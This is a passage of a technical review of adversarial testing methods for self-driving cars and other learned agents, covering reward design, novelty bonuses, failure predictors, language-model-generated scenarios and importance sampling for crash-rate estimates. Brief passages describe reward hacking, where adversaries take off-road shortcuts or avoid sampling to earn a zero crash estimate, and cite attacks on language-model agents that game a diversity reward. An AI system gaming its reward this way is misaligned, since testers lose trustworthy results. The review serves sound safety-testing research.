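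Training started 10 steps before the end, and the starting point moved back 4 steps whenever the adversary caused a collision. If the starting point moved back five times in a row without a collision, the method rejected the original collision as an artefact of the simple simulator. The table gives the number of steps needed to find a collision.

| Difference between simulators | Simple simulator | Detailed, new policy | Detailed, reused policy | Detailed simulator only |
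|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Rounded state variables | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of sensor noise | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| No laser-scanner model | 100,000 | 6,330 | – | 135,000 |

The method always needed fewer detailed steps than a direct search. In the second and third cases, however, it needed more steps in total, including the simple ones, so it saves time only when detailed steps take much longer than simple ones. They did take much longer in DriveSim, an industrial simulator from NVIDIA, where 4,060 steps took 10 hours. At that rate, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days. The researchers did not run a direct search in DriveSim, and the car's software was still the simple driver model from the crossing.

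Reusing the policy from the simple simulator was faster when it worked, but in other trials it found no collision where a new policy did. The rejection rule could therefore discard a real failure. Koren and colleagues recommend trying again with a new policy before giving up. They also acknowledge that starting from failures in the simple simulator can make the search worse at finding failures that exist only in the detailed simulator.

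### Paying for novelty

A tester who wants to keep an ordinary learner can add an exploration bonus. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) gives the usual form:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \eta\, r_t^{\text{novelty}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight of the bonus. One way to measure novelty comes from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. A neural network with fixed random weights produces an output for each state, and a second network learns to predict it. The second network predicts poorly in states unlike those it has trained on, so its error serves as the bonus.

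Ransiek, Langner and colleagues (2024) point out in *GOOSE* that agents that test video games and other software already use bonuses for curiosity or for rarely visited states. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) proposes four bonuses for adversaries that attack a trained agent. They reward the adversary for visiting states evenly, leaving the regions it has explored, luring the agent into bad states, and departing from its own past policies. The third bonus requires some definition of a bad state, so it is closer to a distance reward than the others are.

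He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, tested how well a novelty score helps find failures. Their tool, CureFuzz, repeatedly alters starting conditions instead of training an adversary. It more often alters those that led to unfamiliar states, a low reward for the tested agent, or very different outcomes after a small change. The table compares the average number of crashes it found over five 12-hour runs with the averages for two older tools.

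| Tested agent | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car trained by reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 |
| Car trained by imitation | 86 | 113 | 181 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 183 | 138 | 268 |
| Walking robot | 126 | 281 | 658 |
| Three cooperating agents | 52 | 185 | 85 |

CureFuzz found the most crashes in four of the five cases. In the fifth, G-Model found more by concentrating on positions near the edge of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's crashes were more spread out. The table does not separate the effect of novelty from the effects of the other two preferences. It also omits random testing, which often did as well as MDPFuzz in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

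CureFuzz's apparent gain in variety over MDPFuzz depends on the grid used to count distinct crashes. When He and colleagues divided each variable into 5 intervals, CureFuzz found 10 kinds of crash for the first car and MDPFuzz found 9. With 100 intervals, the counts were 89 and 30.

A novelty bonus also has drawbacks in a search for likely failures. Unfamiliar states tend to follow improbable disturbances, so the bonus works against the likelihood term, although the bonus shrinks as states become familiar. An adversary that controls sensor errors can also earn the bonus by producing strange but harmless readings. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports a similar problem in attacks on language-model agents, where the adversary can satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few attack strategies.

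Other methods keep novelty out of the policy's reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that training a policy to seek novelty is inefficient because the reward keeps changing, and instead uses uncertainty to guide a tree search. Like Go-Explore, the method finds a successful path first and trains a policy afterwards.

### Giving the adversary fewer decisions

Testers can also make exploration easier by having the adversary make fewer decisions. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, the adversary steers two ships towards a third by choosing at most five waypoints for each ship. If each waypoint had five options, ten waypoints would give about 10 million sequences, far fewer than if the adversary acted at every time step.

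The researchers still kept a penalty based on the miss distance and added a reward for headings that would intercept the tested ship. After 10 million training steps, a learner with memory caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations, and two learners without memory did so in 58 and 54. All three received the same guidance, so these results do not show whether a learner that makes only ten decisions needs it. The second adversarial ship may also have mattered more than the reward, because the tested software could avoid only one ship at a time and an earlier version of the method, with a single adversarial ship, had produced only near misses.

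## Guidance learned from experts, data and language models

Most of the hints described so far came from testers who decided in advance what counts as danger, usually a small gap. A model can instead learn to recognise danger from recorded failures or from people's judgements. A language model can also use what it learned about traffic from its training text.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

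A model that predicts failures has to be trained on examples of failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested simulated humanoids that had been trained to stand without falling. A typical one fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting 100 falls would have taken about 11 million episodes, compared with about 300,000 for its entire training. But each humanoid had fallen much more often earlier in training, and the training log recorded those falls, so a model could learn from them.

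The researchers trained a neural network on the last 200,000 episodes of the log. The network's inputs were the starting pose, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the humanoid's actions. Its output was the probability of a fall. They then searched for a failure of the finished humanoid as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 starting poses from the ordinary distribution.
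2. Use the network to estimate the probability of a fall from each.
3. Simulate only the pose with the highest estimate.
4. If the humanoid stays up, draw 10,000 new poses and try again.

Another test used a racing car. The starting condition was the shape of the track, and a failure was hitting a wall. The table gives medians over five agents of each kind.

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
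| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The median saving was 198-fold in episodes for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. In time, the savings were 27-fold and 61-fold.

This method nearly removes the hand-designed hint. The network learned only from whether each episode failed, with no measure of distance or balance. Every candidate came from the ordinary distribution, so the search could not succeed by using an impossible pose.

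The reduction in simulations does not account for those that produced the training log. A developer already has that log, but an outside tester who receives only the finished agent does not. The search also varies only an episode's starting conditions, so it cannot make a pedestrian react to a car. Uesato and colleagues compared the method with random testing and with replaying old failures, but not with a reinforcement learning adversary.

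### Whether weak and strong versions fail alike

The method assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail in ways related to the finished version's failures. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised formula for the probability that version $\theta$ fails from starting condition $x$:

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here $g$ measures how difficult the starting condition is, and $h$ measures how fragile the version is. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the finished one, its log contains 100 times as many examples per episode for learning $g$. The network's estimate of $h$ for the finished version may be badly wrong, but this does not affect the search, because the error multiplies every candidate's score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

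The formula fails if training fixes some weaknesses and not others. Suppose humanoids early in training usually fall when leaning forward and occasionally when their feet are close together, and further training fixes only the first problem. A predictor that relied on the early falls would keep proposing forward-leaning poses. If a weakness appears only at the end of training, the log may contain no examples of it.

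One of the comparisons suggests that the assumption held reasonably well for the humanoids. Rerunning the exact starting poses that had caused falls in training took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, roughly 300 times as many as the predictor needed. For one of the five humanoids, none of the old poses caused a fall. Evidently, the finished agents had learned to handle most of the poses that once made them fall, and the predictor found failures faster because it had learned more generally which poses are difficult.

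The researchers also used the predictor to estimate the overall failure rate. They needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They take this as evidence that the predictor covers all possible failures, but an estimate that omitted half of them would be too low by only a factor of two, which is still within that tolerance. The predictor also outperformed random testing at tighter tolerances, though these results cannot rule out a small failure mode that it always misses.

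### Danger as people judge it

In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) used human judgement to guide adaptive stress testing of a driving program on a simulated three-lane highway. At every step, the adversary gave each of the eight nearest cars one of five commands, such as "brake" or "change lane left", which allows 390,625 combinations. The researchers had no model of how probable each combination was, so they could not use the ordinary likelihood term.

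People labelled recorded moments as dangerous or safe. A Bayesian neural network then learned to predict the labels from the cars' actions, positions and speeds. Such a network gives a range of answers for the same input, and the spread indicates how uncertain it is. With $\mu$ for the mean predicted danger, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the predictions, $h$ for a distance hint and $\beta$ for a weight, the adversary's reward at each step is

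$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h$$

The hint is the gap between the tested car and the vehicle ahead. As printed, the formula would reward a larger gap, so the program presumably reverses this. The researchers intended the reward to rely more on distance when the network is unsure, but the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so the learned part always keeps at least three-quarters of the weight.

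An episode that ends without a failure receives a reward of minus infinity. Taken literally, this reward has the same drawback as the infinite penalty in the original aircraft formula. The learned score could help the search choose among failures but not find its first one. A large finite penalty would preserve some guidance.

Du and Driggs-Campbell ran the same tree search with three rewards: the distance hint alone, the reward learned from people, and one derived from the driving program's own estimates. This third reward is high when the program rates its best action far above its average action. They explain that it can mislead because a car with traffic on three sides at safe distances has only one good action and scores high, while a car that will crash whatever it does scores low.

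They judged each failure by the share of its time steps that were unsafe under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules. In one of two starting situations, the median share rose from 21% with the distance hint to 32% with the reward learned from people, and it also rose in the other. The program's own estimates made little difference. The labelling did not use these rules, so the increases are fairly good evidence that the labels contained information that the distance hint lacked.

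The experiment does not show that the learned reward finds failures faster, because the paper reports neither how long each search took nor how many episodes it used. However, it compares the learned reward with a distance reward using the same learner, which is rare in this literature. Most of the design work shifted from the reward to the labels, though distance remained part of the reward and some of the labelled moments came from searches that used the distance hint.

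### Preferences computed from a formula

In preference learning, a person usually compares two outputs, and a model learns to produce more of the preferred kind. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) trains an adversary this way, but uses a formula instead of a person to compare the outputs.

They start with a model that has learned from Waymo's recorded traffic to predict where a car will go. For each recorded scene, it proposes 32 paths for the adversary's car. Any path that stays on the road and avoids background vehicles beats any path that does not. Between two acceptable paths, the one with the higher score wins if the difference is greater than 0.2. The score is a weighted difference between hostility and a penalty for unnatural driving, such as violent acceleration or spinning on the spot. Hostility is

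$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} 10\,(1 - t/T) & \text{if the cars collide at step } t \text{ of } T \\ e^{-0.2\,d_{\min}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance in metres between the centres of the two cars.

The hand-written formula combines a collision bonus with a distance hint. The model learns only which path won each comparison, but the formula determines the winner, so the design work has moved into the preference pairs. The formula also ranks some near misses above late collisions. Passing within 2 metres earns 0.67, more than a collision in the last 6% of the episode.

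The method's main contribution is control over how hostile the adversary is. Nie and colleagues train one copy of the model with a weight of 0.9 on hostility and 0.1 on realism, and another with the weights reversed. They then blend the two sets of parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

A tester can choose any level of hostility between the two without further training. Against a car that replays its recorded path, the collision rate rose from 16% at the mildest setting to 76% at the most hostile.

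The researchers compared this setting with a hand-written rule that steers the adversary across the tested car's path, and with CAT, which selects the predicted path most likely to cause a collision. They also compared it with GOOSE, the reinforcement learning generator by Ransiek and colleagues.

| Method | Collisions with a replayed car | Collisions with a learned driver | Line-crossing penalty, replayed car |
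|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 100% | 65.6% | 7.7 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 9.1 |
| Preference-trained, most hostile | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.1 |
| GOOSE | 36.1% | 12.5% | 14.5 |

The hand-written rule caused the most collisions, so the case for the preference-trained model depends on realism. The model incurred much lower penalties for unnatural driving and leaving the road, but it had been trained to avoid those same faults. In a more independent comparison of the adversary's motion with recorded traffic, the model's speeds and accelerations were further from real driving than CAT's, though its turning was slightly closer.

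The comparison with GOOSE is not a fair test of reinforcement learning, because Nie and colleagues used a ready-made version of GOOSE instead of training it against the driving programs in their experiment.

Reward hacking can occur with preference pairs too. When the researchers removed the road constraint, the model learned to take off-road shortcuts. A learned reward can also depend on hand-designed rewards and penalties. *AdvDiffuser* (2024), for example, guides a diffusion model with a reward model that learns from specified adversarial rewards and penalties for background collisions.

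### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can write the adversary's reward function as code. In *AED*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description of a driving simulator and a type of accident, such as a collision while the tested car changes lanes to the left. GPT-4o wrote six reward functions for each accident type. The researchers trained an adversary with each function, and a person watched videos of the results and chose the best one.

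The chosen reward for left lane changes first checked that the tested car was making one. It also limited the adversary's steering and acceleration, and checked whether the tested car was at fault. In a second stage, another model learned to distinguish the intended accidents from other episodes, and further training penalised the adversary for causing the wrong type of accident. In one highway setting, this raised the rate of intended accidents from 32% to 89%.

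Qiu and colleagues compared their language-model rewards with VDARS, a reinforcement learning method with a hand-written reward. Each adversary trained for 10 million steps. The tests covered a highway and a roundabout, each with 18 combinations of three driving programs, two or three adversarial cars, and three accident types. The language-model rewards led to more at-fault accidents than VDARS in all 18 highway combinations. At the roundabout, they led to more in 13 combinations and fewer in four.

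This is the section's most direct comparison with a reinforcement learning adversary, but the budgets were not equal. If all six candidates for an accident type trained for the full 10 million steps, choosing a reward took 60 million steps before the second stage began.

Scoring accident types separately also favours the new method, because VDARS trains one adversary for all types. In one highway setting, VDARS caused left-lane-change accidents in 34% of episodes, right-lane-change accidents in 40% and rear-end accidents in 2%, for a total of 76%. The new method's left-lane-change adversary alone reached 100%. The new method stays ahead of the VDARS total in all the highway tests, but at the roundabout the VDARS total exceeds the rate for the best specialised adversary in four of six settings. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the new method, whose figures omit any accidents outside the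 targeted type.

The results on diversity have a similar weakness. VDARS usually found one or two accident types and the new method found nearly three, but the researchers had set the new method to search for all three.

The language model wrote the reward code, but people still defined the accident types to count, set the criteria for a useful accident, and chose among the candidates.

### Language models that write the scenarios

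In Teach-to-Crash, Ghazal and colleagues use a small language model, the Student, to write instructions for two cars around the tested car, instead of training an adversary. Every 10 seconds, each car receives a target speed and one of eight positions relative to the tested car, such as "front left". The simulator runs the scenarios in batches of ten, and the recent results go into the next prompt. A more capable model, the Teacher, adds advice only when the collision rate or the time to collision stops improving.

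The system calculates a criticality score from the estimated time to collision, the minimum distance, the shortfall from a safe distance and the time elapsed before impact. The researchers keep this score for later analysis, and the search does not optimise it. They prompt the Student to produce frequent, early, avoidable and varied collisions. They therefore still write the objectives by hand, but in the prompt and the rule for calling the Teacher, and they give no formula for how the Student should balance them.

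Averaged over two set-ups, 90.8% of the scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79.1% for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that uses the same grid of positions, and 64.0% for ChatScene. However, PAFOT found more collisions per hour of simulated driving (179 compared with 136), and its lead was statistically significant in one of the set-ups. The researchers did not measure the cost of the language-model calls or compare the system with a reinforcement learning adversary.

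The evidence that the Teacher helps is weak. Ghazal and colleagues report that scenarios written with its advice accounted for over 77% of the collisions, but those scenarios also made up 78% of all scenarios in that set-up. In both set-ups, scenarios written without its advice ended in a collision slightly more often (92.6% versus 90.8% in one, 91.8% versus 90.3% in the other). This comparison may understate the Teacher's value, because the Teacher intervenes only when the search has stalled. Running the system with the Teacher switched off throughout would test this more clearly.

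The count of distinct failures is also too high. The system produced about 408 collisions per run, and the researchers counted about 404 of them as distinct. They counted a collision as distinct if any of its 12 instructions differed in position or in its 10-mile-per-hour speed band, so hundreds of small variations on the same cut-in could all count separately.

Language models can also judge scenarios that another program has generated. *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models* (Gao, Piccinini and Betz, 2025) proposes using a language model to decide which scenarios are safety-critical and to give feedback for making harmless ones more dangerous.

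### When one score covers many weaknesses

Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPHINX* that a search should not rely on outcomes alone. Two crashes can earn the same reward even if one car recognised an obstacle too late and the other was responding to irrelevant parts of the road. A generator that receives only the reward cannot distinguish these weaknesses, so it may keep exposing one and neglect the other.

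The premise is correct, since a single number cannot identify a cause. It applies equally to distance, which is zero in every collision. But it does not follow that the search itself needs a diagnosis. Engineers can replay a recorded failure and diagnose it afterwards, and a reward for unfamiliar failures can lead the search elsewhere without explaining any of them. The argument is stronger when the driving program retrains on new scenarios automatically, with no engineer to examine them, as it does in SPHINX:

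1. Analysis software measures which parts of the camera image influence the driving program, how uncertain its decisions are, and how abruptly its controls change.
2. A weighted sum of these measurements selects suspicious stretches of driving.
3. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, labels each stretch as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and suggests a cause.
4. A language model designs a scenario around that cause, and automatic checks reject scenarios that the simulator cannot run or that break physical or traffic rules.
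5. The driving program retrains on the accepted scenarios.

This requires access to the driving program's internals, so it is not black-box testing. The designer must also still choose the weights and prompts and define which image regions matter.

The researchers retrained four driving programs with scenarios from SPHINX, ChatScene or LLM-Attacker, a system in which several language models choose and direct the attacking vehicles. The table shows the percentage of test scenarios that each program then completed without an infraction.

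| Driving program | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22.1% | 41.9% | 57.5% | 85.7% |
| TransFuser | 31.0% | 49.8% | 65.3% | 88.3% |
| TCP | 37.1% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8% | 52.9% | 68.2% | 92.1% |

These gains are large, but they do not test the argument about diagnosis, because the system differs from the other two in many other ways. A test would require running the same system without the diagnosis, for example by telling the language model only that the car had crashed. Do and colleagues report no such experiment and no comparison with a reinforcement learning adversary.

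The test scenarios also came from the three generators being compared, so each retrained program faced some scenarios from its own generator. Nie and colleagues found that driving programs trained with CAT or with the hand-written rule had the lowest collision rates on scenarios from their own generator.

The success rate is an outcome score, so it does not show whether retraining corrected the diagnosed weakness. The most direct evidence about the explanations comes from a 13-frame steering sequence. Hiding the image regions that SPHINX highlighted changed the steering, while hiding random patches had almost no effect. This suggests that the highlighted regions mattered to the steering in that sequence, but it does not support the vision-language model's account of why a crash occurred.

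In one example, a driving program facing a wrong-way vehicle kept accelerating and braked fully only at the last moment. The vision-language model described the program as hesitant. After retraining, the program released the throttle and braked early, at about 40% of full force. The improvement fits the diagnosis, but practice with any oncoming vehicle might have produced the same change.

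## Rewards derived from the crash rate being estimated

The adversaries described so far learn to cause failures, but an adversary can instead learn to make an estimate of the crash rate precise. It still causes many crashes, but each one matters only for how much it improves the estimate. A model of ordinary traffic largely replaces the hand-designed hint.

An early example, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), estimates how often in standard traffic a measure of safety, such as the smallest time to collision in an episode, falls below a threshold.

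### Importance sampling

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in 1 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those. If nothing else causes a crash, the crash rate $P_{\text{fail}}$ is one in a million. An estimate from $N$ ordinary runs has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N P_{\text{fail}}}$, so reaching 10% takes about 100 million runs. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives a figure of 10 billion runs for an error of 1%.

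Importance sampling draws scenarios from an altered distribution $q$ that contains more crashes, then corrects for the alteration. Let $\mathbf{1}_F(x)$ be 1 if scenario $x$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_F(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\mathbf{1}_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

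where the $x_i$ are scenarios drawn from $q$. Each crash counts with a weight of $p/q$ instead of 1.

If the tester makes the other car cut in on half the runs, each crash has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. Crashes now happen in 0.5% of runs, and $0.005 \times 0.0002$ is again one in a million. The squared relative error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{0.005 \times 0.0002^2}{(10^{-6})^2} - 1\right) = \frac{199}{N}$$

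which reaches 10% after about 20,000 runs. Both tests need about 100 crashes, but the altered traffic produces them 5,000 times faster.

An adversary rewarded for every crash would give a bad estimate of the crash rate. If a head-on swerve always causes a crash but happens only once in a billion ordinary runs, the adversary would swerve every time. Each crash would then have a weight of one in a billion, and the estimated crash rate would be about 1,000 times too low.

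### What the adversary should learn

If $q$ can produce every possible crash, the estimate is unbiased, or correct on average. The choice of $q$ then affects only how much the estimate varies from one test to the next. As Corso and colleagues explain, the variance is zero when $q$ is the failure distribution described earlier, which contains only failures, in proportion to their natural probability. Every crash then has the same weight, $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single crash would give the exact rate. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$, so in practice the adversary must learn an approximation.

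Reinforcement learning can do this by estimating $v(s)$, the probability that ordinary traffic leads from state $s$ to a crash. The reward is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The adversary does not maximise this reward. It uses the estimates to decide how often to choose each manoeuvre $u$, which leads to the next state $s'$:

$$q(u \mid s) = p(u \mid s)\,\frac{v(s')}{v(s)}$$

If a cut-in raises the probability of a crash from 1% to 5%, the adversary cuts in five times as often as ordinary drivers do. Over an episode that ends in a crash, where $v = 1$, the weights cancel much as the potentials do in reward shaping:

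$$\prod_k \frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)} = \frac{v(s_0)}{v(s_1)} \cdot \frac{v(s_1)}{v(s_2)} \cdots \frac{v(s_{n-1})}{1} = v(s_0)$$

Every crash from the same start therefore has the same weight, provided the estimates are exact and the tested car does not behave randomly.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used a rule of this kind in a small grid world where the tested agent failed about 4 times in 1,000. The estimate settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for ordinary simulation. The altered episodes were longer, so the method reduced the number of episodes 35-fold but the number of time steps only 9-fold.

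A designer could also reward precision directly. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) aim to minimise the variance of $\mathbf{1}_F\,p/q$. The average of this quantity is fixed as long as $q$ covers every crash, so minimising its variance is equivalent to maximising a reward of $-(p/q)^2$ for a crash and 0 for any other episode. The table applies this reward to the cut-in example.

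| Share of runs with a cut-in | Weight of a crash | Crashes per run | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, as in ordinary traffic | 1 | 0.000001 | $-10^{-6}$ |
| Half | 0.0002 | 0.005 | $-2 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| All | 0.0001 | 0.01 | $-10^{-10}$ |
| None | – | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a case of reward hacking. An adversary that never cuts in earns the best possible reward, and the estimated crash rate is zero. The designer therefore has to force the adversary to keep sampling every manoeuvre. Even then, an adversary that starts from ordinary traffic receives only zero rewards until its first crash, which takes about a million episodes on average. Yang and colleagues instead use a reward of 1 for a crash to learn crash probabilities, and derive $q$ from those.

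### Changing only a few manoeuvres

An episode's weight is the product of the weights of all its manoeuvres. Suppose each manoeuvre's weight has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The variance of the product is $1.01^{10} - 1$, or about 0.1, with ten altered manoeuvres, and about 21,000 with 1,000. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, a 2024 paper, notes that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the size of the problem.

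In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoid this by leaving most of the traffic unchanged. About 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries in the United States in 2018 occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles, so altering one nearby vehicle at a few dangerous moments may be enough. They call the result the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment.

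They first simulated ordinary highway traffic using two collections of driving recordings made by the University of Michigan. Once a second, each vehicle picks one of 33 manoeuvres: a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 accelerations. The probability of each manoeuvre matches how often recorded drivers chose it in a similar situation.

The adversary then takes these steps every second:

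1. For each manoeuvre open to each nearby vehicle, multiply its probability in ordinary traffic (its exposure) by the probability that it leads to a crash (its danger).
2. Add up these products for each vehicle and select the vehicle with the highest total.
3. If that total is above a threshold, alter the vehicle's behaviour for this step. Leave all the others alone.

With $V(u)$ for exposure times danger and $C$ for the selected vehicle's total, the altered distribution is

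$$q(u) = \varepsilon\,p(u) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u)}{C}$$

The first part keeps every ordinary manoeuvre possible, which makes the estimate unbiased even if the danger values are wrong. The table gives an invented example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

| Manoeuvre | Exposure | Danger | Exposure × danger | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 2 |
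| Brake hard | 0.010 | 0.1% | 0.00001 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 5% | 0.00005 | 0.417 | 0.0024 |

Drivers brake hard ten times as often as they cut in, but cutting in is 50 times as dangerous, so the adversary cuts in more often than it brakes hard. A manoeuvre that real drivers never perform has zero exposure, so the adversary never chooses it, however dangerous it would be.

The tested car is a black box, so Feng and colleagues calculated the danger values for a stand-in, a simple driver model that combines the Intelligent Driver Model with a lane-changing rule. For situations where one car follows another, they used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a crash, which took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For other situations, they looked one step ahead and averaged over what the stand-in might do.

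The tests were run on two simulated cars, one built from the same driver models as the stand-in and the other trained by reinforcement learning. Each test covered 400 metres, and the evaluation stopped once the whole 90% confidence interval was within 30% of the estimate.

| | Car built from driver models | Car trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash in ordinary traffic | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
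| Tests needed, ordinary traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests needed, altered traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Speed-up | about 500 | about 6,000 |

The adversary altered fewer than 2% of nearby manoeuvres, or about 1.5 per test. For the second car, the estimates from the two kinds of traffic also agreed for each of five crash types, within the chosen precision. This is strong evidence that the weighting works in this simulator. But the comparison required over 100 million ordinary tests, which is feasible only for a simple simulated car.

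The second car crashed in 4.6% of altered tests, nearly 300,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic, but the number of tests needed for the same precision fell only 6,000-fold. Because the weights were uneven, the estimate needed about 1,000 crashes in altered traffic to be as precise as one from about 23 crashes in ordinary traffic. Crash counts are therefore a poor measure of this kind of adversary.

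The speed-up is uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the evaluation ten times at each of three values of $\varepsilon$, the second car needed an average of only 2,270 to 9,400 tests, which implies a speed-up of 15,000 to 62,000 times. The stopping rule may contribute to this spread. Until an evaluation produces a crash with a large weight, its estimated error is too low, so it may stop too soon.

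### Removing uneventful driving from the training data

Feng and colleagues' adversary learned only a simple car-following task. Training a neural network to handle whole traffic scenes is harder because samples with information about crashes are so rare, as Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A policy-gradient method averages the gradients from many samples to update the network's parameters. If only one sample in a million contains information about crashes, a batch of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing no such samples. An untrained network still produces a gradient for every sample, so the update is almost pure noise.

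Let $X$ be the gradient from one sample and $\rho$ the fraction of samples that are critical, meaning that they carry information about crashes. Gradients from uncritical samples average out to zero, so replacing them with zero leaves the expected update unchanged. It also lowers the variance. If $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance with all samples and $\sigma_2^2$ the variance with only the critical ones, then

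$$\sigma_2^2 \le \rho\,\sigma_1^2$$

If $\rho$ is one in a million, the variance falls at least a million-fold. The result assumes that the squared gradients are on average equally large in critical and uncritical samples. Liu and Feng consider this realistic mainly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random.

The theorem gives a way to remove noise, but not the missing critical samples. A batch of 1,000 samples from ordinary traffic would still usually contain no critical ones, so the training data has to come from more dangerous traffic. Keeping only crashes would not work either. Liu and Feng point out that the learner also needs near misses to learn what separates a crash from an escape, and that much of a crash recording is uneventful until another vehicle does something dangerous.

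Dense reinforcement learning applies this idea to sequences of states. The version by Yang and colleagues, which stores its estimates in a table, works as follows:

1. Start an episode in a state that the stand-in models mark as critical.
2. Simulate the episode and record its states and manoeuvres.
3. Remove the uncritical states and connect each critical state directly to the next.
4. Pass the reward for a crash back along the shortened sequence.

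Suppose a cut-in at step 20 leads to hard braking at step 180, with nothing critical in between. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses 80% of its value over those 160 steps. Removing the uneventful steps makes the two events adjacent. The adversary does not change the traffic in uncritical states, so removing those states discards none of its decisions. However, the stand-ins may mark a state as uncritical when it is dangerous for the tested car.

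### Tests with a real car

Liu, Feng and other researchers used dense reinforcement learning to train neural networks that control the traffic around a real car. Mcity, a research partnership led by the University of Michigan, describes the experiment in *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). The car drove around Mcity's test track in Ann Arbor, which imitates city streets, and a highway track in nearby Ypsilanti. Its computer received simulated vehicles as if they were on the road, so a virtual driver could run a red light in front of the car without endangering anyone.

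The reported speed-up over ordinary traffic was between 1,000-fold and 100,000-fold. Human drivers in Michigan crash about once in 333,000 miles, so a tester would need about 33 million miles of ordinary traffic to record 100 crashes. The speed-up would reduce this to between 330 and 33,000 miles.

In the track tests, the car's motion was real, including its braking and steering, but the other vehicles were still simulated. The tests therefore did not check the traffic model. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be about half the true rate, both on a track and in a simulator.

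### A crash rate for Autoware

Recordings of ordinary driving contain too few crashes to show how often drivers make serious mistakes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds human error to its traffic model. Each simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers then adjust the probabilities of different errors, by a factor of 0.5 to 2 per round, until the mix of simulated crashes resembles real crash statistics.

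The resulting traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics, which weakens this match as evidence of realism. They also had no real data to check traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. The group's open-source simulator, described in *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), generated the traffic. After about 3,500 simulated laps of the Mcity track, the estimate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers gave the program the true positions of other vehicles, so the figure excludes crashes that faulty perception would cause.

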